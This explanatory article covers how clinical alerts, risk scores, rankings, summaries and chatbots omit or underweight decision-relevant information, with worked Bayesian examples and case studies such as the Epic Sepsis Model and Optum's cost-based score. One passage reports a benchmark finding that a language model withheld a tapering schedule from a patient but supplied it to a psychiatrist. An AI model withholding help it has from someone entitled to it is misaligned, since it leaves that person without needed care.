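# Omission and underweighting of decision-relevant information by automated decision-support systems

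## What does it mean for a decision-support system to leave out or underweight information?

A decision-support system is software that selects, scores, summarises or recommends for a person who makes the decision. Hospitals use them to warn doctors about risky prescriptions, transplant services to work out who should get the next donor organ, and employers to sort job applications. Armed forces want them too, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has reviewed proposals to use them at the operational level of war, where commanders have to take in a lot of information quickly. General-purpose chatbots now count as decision-support systems too, because people ask them what to do. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of American physicians use large language models.

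A decision-support system can fail even when every word of its output is true. The more familiar worry is an error of commission, in which the system produces something false or recommends something harmful. An omission occurs when the output leaves out a fact or an option that the decision needs. Underweighting, which some writers call "downweighting", is harder to define. It occurs when the system uses or shows the information, but the information influences the output less than its value as evidence warrants. In both cases the information must be decision-relevant, meaning that it could change which action is best, given the decision-maker's goals.

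### Five kinds of output

What an omission looks like depends on what the system produces.

An alert is a message that appears when a patient's record matches a rule. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes an alert, used at several healthcare organisations, that suggested beta-blockers, a class of heart drug, for cardiac patients who were not taking one. It failed to appear for patients who used timolol eye drops, which contain a beta-blocker but treat glaucoma. The rule checked the drug's ingredient but not its route, so it counted these patients as already on heart treatment, and their doctors never saw the suggestion. Underweighting in alerts tends to come from thresholds. *Impact of an Alert-Based Inpatient Clinical Decision Support Tool* describes a warning about drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm.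 The warning appears only if an earlier heart tracing showed a QTc interval (roughly, the time the heart takes to contract and recover, corrected for heart rate) of 500 milliseconds or more, so a doctor whose patient had a reading of 498 sees no warning, just as if the reading had been normal.

A risk score turns many measurements into one number. The UK has used the Transplant Benefit Score to allocate donor livers since 2018. It combines seven facts about the donor with 21 about the recipient (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*). The score measures benefit over five years, so it leaves out any life a patient would gain after the fifth year. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out that some younger patients seem unable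 to get a liver however ill they are. That looks like underweighting, because the score does count how ill these patients are, but not enough to get them a liver.

A ranking usually leaves out whatever falls below the cutoff. A recruiter who reads only the top ten of four hundred applications never sees the eleventh candidate, who is effectively not an option. A hiring tool that Amazon built and later dropped is an example of underweighting, as it consistently rated women's CVs below men's. In *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures*, Chanda and Banerjee (2022) think the tool had probably learnt from a mostly male workforce to reward verbs more common on men's CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". If so, the women's CVs listed their qualifications, but the tool gave them too little weight.

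A hospital summary omits a patient's penicillin allergy if the allergy appears nowhere in it, and underweights the allergy if it appears in the last line, between a childhood case of measles and a broken wrist.

When a chatbot gives free-form advice, omission and underweighting can be hard to distinguish from ordinary caution. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested language models on clinical questions and scored each answer separately for harm by omission and harm by commission. In one scenario, a patient has taken the sedative alprazolam (Xanax) three times a day for three years, has ten days of pills left, and cannot find a doctor to prescribe more for another six weeks. The patient asks for a tapering schedule. In five runs, Anthropic's model Claude Opus never supplied one, though all five answers warned against stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get a bridging prescription. When the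 same case was presented as a question from a psychiatrist, all five answers included a schedule, so the model had the information. The asker's identity may not fully explain the difference, because the two questions also differed in wording and in whether a doctor was supervising. Withholding the schedule also had some justification, since the benchmark's own reference answer treats a ten-day taper as an emergency bridge, too short for a safe full withdrawal. But the patient was going to run out of pills anyway and needed more help than the model provided.

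In a clear case of underweighting, ChatGPT Health, the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, identified a warning sign that had almost no effect on its recommendation. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes the test case, a man whose asthma attack had not eased after four uses of his inhaler. The tool's explanation listed his raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that he was not breathing well enough, but added that the findings did not prove immediate respiratory failure. The tool recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, although the physicians who set the correct answers had rated the case an emergency.

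### An accurate summary that misleads

An invented patient helps to separate some failures that people often run together. A woman of 74 with an arthritic knee sees a doctor who has never met her and who is thinking of prescribing ibuprofen tablets. Software has condensed her record to this:

> A 74-year-old woman has osteoarthritis of the right knee. Paracetamol has not relieved the pain. Her kidney function is normal, her blood pressure is well controlled, and she has no known drug allergies.

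Every sentence in the summary is true, but it leaves out a hospital admission in her record from two years ago for a bleeding stomach ulcer, which began while she was taking ibuprofen. The true sentences make this omission harder to notice because they cover kidneys, blood pressure and allergies, which a doctor checks before prescribing an anti-inflammatory drug. The summary therefore looks complete, and the doctor has no particular reason to look for what is missing.

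A summary that leaves out the patient's ulcer omits a fact. The system omits an option if the summary mentions the ulcer but the software then offers only ibuprofen tablets or codeine, and not an anti-inflammatory gel for the knee. The system underweights the ulcer if it notes the bleed but still lists ibuprofen tablets first. The sentence "has taken ibuprofen before without problems" would be a hallucination if it appeared in the summary, because the source does not support it.

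Leaving information out can be hard to distinguish from recording it wrongly. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a 2026 test of software that writes up medication histories from video, includes a patient whose prawn allergy was recorded as "nil known". The study counts this as an error of commission, which seems right, because a careful doctor may ask about a blank allergy field but would take "nil known" as an answer.

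The summary of the woman with the bad knee would pass a check for accuracy alone. That is one reason Goodman, lead author of a 2024 commentary in the medical journal *JAMA*, wants standards for machine-written clinical summaries that go beyond accuracy, according to the trade news site EHRIntelligence.

### Two meanings of "error of omission"

The term "omission error" is confusing because research on automated aids uses it for a person's failure rather than the system's. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA on how people work with automated aids, uses it for people's failure to notice a problem because the aid failed to detect it. Medicine has the same usage, and *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* quotes a definition of omission as "failing to act because of not being prompted to do so". The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats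 such errors as one result of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. "Missed-event error" is a clearer name for the person's failure and leaves "omission" free to describe the system's.

Skitka's first experiment separates a system's omissions from its users' missed-event errors. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they had to respond to gauges and to points on a map. Some had an aid that announced events as they happened, and the rest had only the instruments. The experimenters had the aid omit six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The students with the aid knew that it was fallible and that their instruments were always right, so they had the information they needed to catch every event.

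People also fail to act when the system has omitted nothing. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants made omission errors in 77.8% of scenarios where the software failed to raise an alert it should have raised, in 49.1% where they had no software, and in 8.3% where a correct alert appeared, because they overrode it. The study counts all of these as omission errors. Readers therefore can't tell from a figure for "omission errors" how often a system leaves things out unless they know whether the researchers counted the system's errors or its users' errors.

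Wu and colleagues examine omissions by both language models and physicians. Their benchmark, NOHARM, counts an omission when a model's advice lacks an action that specialists consider appropriate. They also ran a randomised study with 101 physicians, many of whom left good recommendations out of their own plans after the AI assistant had suggested them. The benchmark's automatic grader often marks an action as omitted when the advice implies it without stating it. Wu and colleagues suggest that if a clinician blindly follows such a plan as though it were complete, the failure may be better described as human error. That is reasonable for a step any doctor would add unprompted, but less convincing when the doctor has no way of knowing that a step is missing.

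*MDEF-AI*, a 2026 paper on evaluating clinical AI, proposes the term "AI Omission Trust" for the tendency to treat a missing alert or a low score as positive evidence that the patient is safe. This tendency links what the system misses to the error the person then makes.

### Where the loss happens

Chanda and Banerjee offer the most usable scheme for tracing an omission to its source. They start with the organisational theorist Russell Ackoff's definitions: an error of commission is doing something one should not have done, and an error of omission is not doing something one should have done. They then sort failures of AI systems by stage (input, processing, output) and identify 28 factors, half of them omissions. The scheme allows three quite different explanations of the case of the woman with the ulcer.

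| Stage | An omission at this stage, in Chanda and Banerjee | How the ulcer could disappear | The repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The system misses a channel of relevant information | The admission is in another hospital's records | Connect the records |
| Processing | The logic fails to deal adequately with a salient part of the input | The model has the full record and drops the admission when it condenses | Change the model or its instructions |
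| Output | The result does not reach the intended person in time | The full summary mentions the ulcer, but the screen cuts off after five lines | Change the display |

The doctor sees the same five sentences each time, which is why Chanda and Banerjee look for a processing error only after ruling out input errors, and for an output error only after ruling out both. A better model will not recover a record it never received. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*, which sorts an AI tool's mistakes into seven types, likewise counts evidence the tool missed in the source separately from evidence it had no access to. The timolol case is a processing error because drug databases give eye drops their own code, but the list of matching drugs went by ingredient and lost that distinction.

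The scheme needs some adjustment for decision support. Chanda and Banerjee wrote it largely with autonomous systems in mind, such as a driverless shuttle bus that did not sound its horn at a reversing lorry. Their output stage therefore covers any action the system could not take or did not complete, which is broader than what a system shows on a screen. Underweighting also has no category of its own. It falls somewhere between two of their processing factors, an omission (too little attention to what is salient) and a commission (too much attention to what is not). Their example of the commission is a camera at a Scottish football ground that kept following the referee's bald head instead of the ball. It matters little whether we say the camera underweighted the ball or overweighted the head, and Chanda and Banerjee acknowledge that their categories are not airtight.

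### Leaving things out is not in itself a fault

A summary has to leave out part of the record, and a score replaces many numbers with one. Chanda and Banerjee note that every AI system has a step that reduces the data. Too many columns slow the system, overlapping columns distort its output, and each extra column requires more training examples. Chanda and Banerjee also list irrelevant input as a separate type of error.

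Too much output also causes problems. Wright and colleagues describe duplicate-drug alerts that appear when a doctor prescribes steroid tablets to someone who already uses a steroid cream. These alerts are useless, annoy doctors, and contribute to alert fatigue. NOHARM allows for this in its scoring. Three physicians rate each possible action from 1 to 9, and a model loses marks for leaving out an action only if that action is rated 7 or higher. Actions rated 4 to 6 carry no harm rating whether the model includes them or not.

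In one case described by Wright and colleagues, a single setting caused both a good omission and a bad one. An organisation had configured its duplicate-drug alert to turn off whenever the two prescriptions were for different routes into the body. This works well for the antifungal ketoconazole, since a patient can safely use the shampoo and take the tablets. But the setting also suppressed the alert for patients who were taking one anticoagulant by mouth and about to get another by injection, which is probably a mistake. The software withheld the same warning in both cases, but the warning would have changed what the doctor ought to do only in the second.

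## When does a missing fact make a decision worse?

Decision theorists measure how much a fact matters to a decision by its value of information. This value is the expected utility of choosing the best action after seeing the fact, minus the expected utility of choosing the best action without seeing it. Utility is how good an outcome is by the decision-maker's own standards, and the expectation averages over everything the fact might turn out to be. If the best action is the same in every case, the two expected utilities are equal and the fact has no value for that decision. It may still be surprising, or matter a great deal for another decision.

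### A worked example

Suppose that 2% of patients with a certain complaint have a disease. The doctor can treat or not treat, and has no further test to order. Failing to treat a sick patient costs 9 units of health, and treating a healthy one costs 1. If the probability of disease is p, withholding treatment costs 9p on average and giving it costs 1 − p, so treatment is the better choice when p is above 10%. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the general rule, which they credit to Pauker and Kassirer:

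treatment threshold = 1 / (1 + benefit/harm)

Here the benefit is what a sick patient gains from treatment (9) and the harm is what a healthy patient loses by it (1).

The patient's record contains two findings. Finding A is three times as common in the sick as in the healthy, so it has a likelihood ratio of 3. Finding B occurs in 75% of the sick and 15% of the healthy, a ratio of 5. Within each group, patients with A are as likely to have B as patients without A, so the doctor can multiply the ratios. The odds of disease start at 2 to 98, or 0.020. Multiplying by 3 gives 0.061, a probability of 5.8%. Multiplying again by 5 gives 0.306, or 23.4%. A patient with both findings should get treatment.

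Suppose that software summarises the record and leaves out B. A doctor who infers nothing from the omission stays at 5.8% and withholds treatment. A doctor who takes the omission to mean that B is absent multiplies the odds by 25/85 instead of 5, gets 1.8%, and also withholds treatment. The second doctor's estimate is less accurate but does no more harm here. If the harm of missing the disease were 24 instead of 9, the threshold would be 4%, and the first doctor would treat the patient despite the omission while the second would not.

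If a doctor knows that a patient has A but not whether the patient has B, the doctor withholds treatment, and the expected loss is 9 × 5.8%, or 0.52. A doctor who also learns whether the patient has B treats only the 18% of patients with A who have both. The expected loss then falls to 0.27, of which 0.14 comes from needlessly treating healthy patients with B and 0.13 from not treating sick patients without B. Learning whether the patient has B is therefore worth about 0.25, nearly half of the original loss.

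All of that value comes from the patients who have B. The omission raises the expected loss for each of them from 0.77 to 2.11. It makes no difference for the other 82%, because the doctor would have withheld treatment from them anyway.

### When an omission costs nothing

B can change the decision only if the probability of disease, before the doctor learns about B, is between about 2.2% and 27.4%. Outside that range, the probability stays on the same side of the 10% threshold whether or not the patient has B. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two such limits for diagnostic tests, a "testing" threshold and a "test-treatment" threshold. Its limits also account for the risks of the test, which narrow the range in which testing is worthwhile. Reading a fact already on file carries almost no risk, so the range for that fact is about as wide as it can be.

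Because the starting probability of 2% is just below the range, neither finding leads to treatment on its own. The probability of disease is 9.3% if the doctor knows only that the patient has B, and 5.8% if the doctor knows only that the patient has A. A designer who tested the findings one at a time and dropped any that never changed a decision would drop both, even though together they justify treatment.

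A fact can be worth much more in combination with another fact than alone. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) consider a disease that affects 0.1% of people, where a doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of the sick and wrongly flag 1% of the healthy. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. Guo, Wu and colleagues describe an extreme version in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, where the decision-maker needs to know whether two coin flips differ and either result is useless without the other. They propose valuing each fact by its Shapley value, which is its average contribution across all the combinations of facts it could join.

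The value of a fact also depends on what the patient wants. Djulbegovic and colleagues object that the original threshold model did not explicitly account for this, and they add a term for how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment. If the patient in the example minds those harms three times as much, the threshold rises to 25%, and even both findings together no longer justify treatment. B is then no longer relevant to the decision, although the medical evidence is the same.

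### Underweighting as an exponent

Underweighting fits into the same calculation if the doctor raises B's likelihood ratio to a power w before multiplying. In logarithms, where multiplication becomes addition, the formula is:

log(odds of disease) = log(prior odds) + log(3) + w × log(5)

A weight w of 1 gives B its full effect, and a weight of 0 is the same as leaving B out and inferring nothing from its absence. In natural log odds, the prior and finding A total −2.79, and the treatment threshold is −2.20. B adds 1.61 at full weight and must add about 0.60 to reach the threshold, so the decision flips when w falls below about 0.37.

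| What happens to finding B | Weight w | Probability of disease | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| It counts in full | 1 | 23.4% | Treat |
| It counts for half | 0.5 | 12.0% | Treat |
| It counts for a quarter | 0.25 | 8.4% | Do not treat |
| The summary omits it and the doctor infers nothing | 0 | 5.8% | Do not treat |
| The summary omits it and the doctor assumes it is absent | −0.76 | 1.8% | Do not treat |

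Halving B's weight does no harm to this patient, but cutting it to a third does as much harm as leaving B out. The harm from underweighting therefore depends on how close the other evidence has brought the patient to the threshold. A risk score could underweight B for everyone but change the decision for only a few. ChatGPT Health's handling of the asthma case looks like a case of low w, since the raised carbon dioxide moved its recommendation too little. The last row of the table has a negative weight because a doctor who assumes that an unmentioned finding is absent counts its absence as evidence against the disease, even though the patient has the finding.

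### The ideal reasoner

A perfectly rational decision-maker never loses, on average, by learning a new fact, since she can always ignore it and act as she would have without it. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) builds on a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which one experiment, or source of information, is more informative than another if any expected losses attainable with the second are also attainable with the first, whatever the decision problem. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever someone could imitate the second experiment by randomly scrambling the result of the first, without knowing the truth. He also proved the converse for two possible states of the world, such as sick and healthy. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) extended the theory to experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

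An ideal reasoner with unlimited time could make every decision at least as well from a record as from its summary, because it could produce the summary from the record. The reverse doesn't hold, since nobody can rebuild the record from the summary.

Two summaries of the same record often cannot be ranked. For the woman with the arthritic knee, a summary that mentioned her ulcer but not her kidney function would be better for some prescriptions and worse for others than one that did the reverse. If the software has no information about which decision its reader faces, there is no single best summary for it to produce.

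### Counting the same evidence twice

People fall short of a perfectly rational judge partly because they don't fully use the information they have. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether videos were deepfakes. They measured how much a perfectly rational judge could gain by adding each of seven features of the video to the participants' own answers. A flickering face offered the largest gain, so people were using it poorly, whereas the computer model assisting them already used it well. Seeing the model's prediction helped people use this feature better, but they still missed much of its value.

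People can also make worse decisions with true, informative advice than without it. Amin and colleagues express the effect of AI advice as the most an ideal reasoner could gain from it, given what the person already knows, minus a penalty for how the person misuses it. Advice does harm when the penalty is larger than that potential gain.

The penalty they study comes from correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when they rest on the same evidence. Suppose the doctor in the example has seen finding A herself, and the software then flags the patient because of A. The flag adds no information, but if she counts it as a separate finding, she multiplies the odds by 3 twice, gets a probability of 15.5%, and treats a patient whose real probability of disease is 5.8%. She would have decided correctly without the flag. In the log-odds formula, she has given A a weight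 of 2.

In the model, the person and the AI system each average a number of cues from a common pool, and the overlap is the share of the AI system's cues that the person already has. If the overlap is below one half, advice always helps, however weak the AI system is. Above one half, a weak AI system makes the person worse, and it starts to help only when its precision (the inverse of its variance) exceeds

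(2 × overlap − 1) × (precision of the prior + precision of the person's own information)

Amin and colleagues plot an example in which the prior and the person's information are equally precise and the overlap is 0.67. In this example, the AI system's advice is worth showing only if the system is at least 68% as precise as the person. Retraining it on more of the same material would not reduce the overlap, because it would keep picking up familiar and unfamiliar cues in roughly the same proportion. Amin and colleagues therefore suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss.

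Under the paper's formula, misjudging the overlap raises squared error by at most about 2% in that example and about 7% if the overlap is 0.85, which is fairly mild. But squared error grows smoothly, while a decision can change abruptly at a threshold, as it did when the doctor counted A twice and made the wrong choice. The model also assumes that people know exactly how reliable both sources are and misjudge only the overlap, which is a generous assumption. The work is theoretical, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real settings to later research.

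### Choosing which facts to show

When readers have limited time, software has to select which facts to show, and the best selection depends on how readers interpret it. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) models an algorithm that has every feature of a case but can show the reader only a few. The algorithm's designer and the reader want the same outcome, so the designer has no strategic reason to withhold facts. A naive reader takes the displayed facts at face value and fills in the rest from general knowledge. A sophisticated reader also knows the selection rule and draws conclusions from which facts are displayed. If the rule is to mention B whenever the patient has it, a naive doctor who sees only A keeps an estimate of 5.8%, while a sophisticated one correctly lowers it to 1.8%.

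The two readers can need very different selections. In a simplified version of one of Guo and Spiess's examples, a case consists of two numbers. The first is 0 or 1, the second is 0 or 9, all four combinations are equally likely, and the algorithm can show only one number. Suppose it shows the first number when the sum is odd and the second when the sum is even. A sophisticated reader who sees that the first number is 1 knows that the sum is odd, so the second must be 0. She can recover both numbers in every case. A naive reader who sees the same 1 guesses 4.5 for the second number, the midpoint of 0 and 9. His average squared error across the four cases is 10.25. It would be only 0.25 if the algorithm always showed him the second number, which is harder to guess, but the sophisticated reader could then no longer work out the first number.

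Selections for sophisticated readers are also much harder to compute. The algorithm can handle each case separately for a naive reader, trying every small set of facts and keeping the one that leaves the reader closest to the truth. A sophisticated reader, however, interprets a displayed fact by considering which other cases would have led to the same display, so the algorithm has to choose the displays for all cases together. Guo and Spiess prove that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general, even if every feature is a yes-or-no fact and the algorithm may show only one. They recommend designing for naive readers. When the features are yes-or-no facts and independent of one another, the best rule for such readers is to show whatever is most surprising about the case.

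Showing a naive reader more information can make his beliefs less accurate. Suppose a patient has one of two conditions or neither, all three possibilities are equally likely, and the truth is neither. If the software reports only that the first condition is absent, the reader raises his probability for the second from a third to a half. Although the report is true, it leaves him further from the truth overall than if he had seen nothing.

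Guo and Spiess found a similar effect in data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul, where a simulated naive reader had to estimate each home's price and its undisclosed features. They scaled the error so that showing nothing scores 1. Showing the same ten features for every home reduced the error to 0.385, showing all 43 reduced it to 0.236, and showing ten chosen separately for each home reduced it to 0.160. However, the algorithm chose features by how much they reduced the error for that particular home, and calculating this error requires the actual price, which the reader is trying to estimate. A hospital system that doesn't yet know the diagnosis cannot select facts this way, so we should not expect its choice of ten facts to beat the full record by anywhere near this margin.

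When the algorithm showed one well-chosen feature of each real home, a simulated sophisticated reader did worse than a naive one (0.439 against 0.392). Guo and Spiess attribute this to their statistical model of the housing market, which is only approximate and led the sophisticated reader to infer too much from the choice of feature. Similarly, a doctor who assumes a patient doesn't have B because the software didn't mention it is relying on the software to follow its rule. If the software omits B for one in five patients who have it, her estimate when B isn't mentioned should be 2.7% instead of 1.8%. For the patients whose B was omitted, the probability given the full record is 23.4%.

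## How do risk scores, alerts and rankings lose information?

A predictive model can use only the facts that someone has recorded in a place the software can reach. Suppose a hospital wants to score each patient's risk of falling on the ward, and the true risk, in percent, is

risk = 3 + 2 × (takes a sedative) + 6 × (has fallen before)

where each bracket is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Family doctors keep the records of earlier falls in a separate database, so the hospital's model has only the sedative to go on. Half of the patients on sedatives have fallen before, against one in ten of the others. The model therefore settles on the average for each group, which is 8% for patients on sedatives and 3.6% for everyone else. A patient who has fallen before but takes no sedative has a true risk of 9% and gets a score of 3.6%.

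The gap also distorts the weight of the fact that the model does have. The sedative now appears to add 4.4 points of risk instead of 2, because it gets the blame for some of the earlier falls. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and in a linear model it has a simple formula:

learned weight of x = true weight of x + (true weight of the missing z) × (average rise in z per unit of x)

Here the sedative's weight is 2 + 6 × 0.4 = 4.4, instead of 2. A hospital that took its patients off sedatives because of this model would expect more than twice the benefit it would get. If sedatives and earlier falls were unrelated, the sedative's weight would be correct, but patients who had fallen before would still get scores that were too low.

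Connecting the two databases would fix the problem in this example. An unconnected target database also matters in the military case at Minab, in Iran. Even when data are connected, the way they are coded can erase information. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that 91% of the pneumonia patients in one dataset had a heart rate of 0, and that none had a rate between 40 and 120. The dataset apparently used 0 for both a normal heart rate and an unmeasured one, so no model could tell the two apart.

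Stale records are harder to spot than missing ones, because the field contains a value. If a patient has lost 20 kilograms since the hospital last weighed her, software using the old weight may suggest too high a dose. Some scores are out of date by design. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial score that uses insurance claims from the previous year, so heart failure diagnosed this spring has no effect on this year's score.

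### Asthma and pneumonia

Omitted-variable bias can make a risk factor look protective. In the mid-1990s an American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One system learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. Caruana and colleagues explain that this pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthmatic patients home without that treatment.

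Suppose, using invented numbers, that asthma adds 8 percentage points to the risk of death, intensive care removes 15, and asthmatic patients are 80 percentage points more likely to get intensive care. The formula then gives asthma a weight of 8 − 15 × 0.8 = −4, so asthma appears to lower the risk. Adding intensive care to the model's inputs would not fully solve the problem, because the hospital would need predictions for asthmatic patients without intensive care, and the data would contain few such patients.

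The project's most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted facts about the patient. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient who died above a random survivor, so guessing gets 0.5. The researchers chose logistic regression anyway. Both models had learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see and change its weight in the logistic regression, while they could not tell what similar patterns the network had learned.

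Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. They fitted a model that adds up a separate curve for each fact and ten interactions between pairs of facts, so a doctor can inspect every part of it. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma pattern appeared again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also looked protective in the model, probably for the same reason. An expert can delete or redraw any curve that looks wrong.

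*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents a tool for making such edits and uses it to remove the asthma effect, so that asthmatic patients are given an average risk. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) objects that this changes the weights without fixing the underlying fault, which is that the model estimates whether a patient will survive with the usual hospital care, while its users want to know whether the patient would survive at home. The objection seems right, since an edit helps only the groups whose weights look odd to somebody.

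Treatment may not explain the whole pattern. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* found that among intensive-care patients with severe sepsis, 21.6% of those with stable asthma died within 28 days, against 34.4% of those without asthma. All of them were in intensive care, so admission alone cannot account for the difference, although doctors may admit asthmatic patients at an earlier stage of illness. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a meta-analysis of COVID-19 patients in Spain, also found lower odds of death with asthma (odds ratio 0.78). Neither study covers the pneumonia patients of the 1990s, but both are a reason to set the asthma weight to zero rather than guess a positive one.

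### Cost as a stand-in for need

A model can also receive the right information but underweight it because its designers trained it to predict the wrong thing. Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer and colleagues examined a score that one large hospital used to select patients for its programme. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, doctors considered those between the 55th and 97th, and the process never put forward anyone ranked lower.

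The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The algorithm used diagnoses as inputs but predicted the next year's medical costs, which it did about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, probably in part because they had poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. An illness that led to little spending therefore added little to the score. Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that without the gap in health between Black and White patients with the same score, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those who qualified automatically, instead of 17.7%.

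They then trained three models in the same way on different targets and looked at the top 3% of patients each one picked.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

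The choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients, while the models looked much more alike on the usual measures of accuracy.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own set of 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. That result comes from an experiment that the researchers hoped would lead to a new version, not from a score in use. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) has since compared a cost-trained model with a health-trained one, both built on the original study's features. Switching the target changed the gap by 0.47 conditions in a group that averaged 1.35.

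Optum, which makes the algorithm, called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems also use many other data to choose patients, as Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. New York regulators told the company to show that the algorithm does not discriminate or to stop using it, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. The hospital's data only weakly support Optum's reply. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, so the doctors' extra knowledge changed little.

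When a model predicts the wrong target, adding data can make its rankings worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits this case to examine how the choice of risk factors matters. Suppose people who live far from a clinic are just as ill as others but see doctors less. Adding distance to the model would improve its cost predictions but push these patients further down the ranking.

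### Rare but decisive facts

Designers often penalise large weights to stop a model from fitting noise, a practice called regularisation. Take a yes-or-no fact that is true of k patients, and suppose the rest of a linear model is already correct. If the outcomes of these k patients lie d above what the rest of the model predicts, a model without a penalty gives the fact a weight of d. Ridge regression, which penalises the square of each weight with strength λ, gives it

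weight = d × k / (k + λ)

If λ is 50, ridge regression keeps 99% of the weight of a fact true of 5,000 patients, but only 17% of the weight of a fact true of ten. The lasso, which penalises the absolute size of each weight, subtracts λ/k from d and stops at zero, so it drops the fact when k × d is less than λ. Many programs first rescale every input to the same spread, which largely removes ridge regression's extra shrinkage of the weights of rare facts but only reduces the lasso's.

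In the earlier treatment example, the decision changed once finding B had less than 37% of its proper weight, so shrinkage to 17% would have left the patient untreated. (The ridge formula is exact only for linear models, but models of log odds behave similarly.) Overall accuracy would barely fall. If a fact decides the outcome for ten patients in 10,000, ignoring it lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

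Shrinkage is often sensible, because ten patients with a rare condition may have done badly by chance. It does harm when other research has already shown that the condition is dangerous but the model has data on only those ten patients. *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction* (2026) deals with this by limiting a model's weights to ranges from published evidence. In models of cardiovascular death trained at single hospitals and tested at 32 others, the limits raised the average AUC from 0.656 to 0.725. The method also beat ridge regression on a second dataset. These results are averages over all patients, so they do not show how much patients with rare conditions gained.

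### From a graded risk to silence

Alerts based on risk scores have the same cutoff problem as the heart-rhythm warning described earlier. The best-studied case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the medical-records company Epic released in 2018. Hundreds of American hospitals have used it. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. The model updates every patient's risk score every 15 minutes.

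In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the Epic Sepsis Model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. They used an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time. Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

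Besides the threshold, the way Epic defined sepsis was also a problem. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict the cases that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised them. This target could leave out the cases clinicians miss, which are where an alert is most useful.

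A later study of 77,000 patients measured how much the model depended on what doctors already suspected. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model ranked patients with sepsis above the others 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole stay. This fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

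Epic released a clearly better second version in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the old version.

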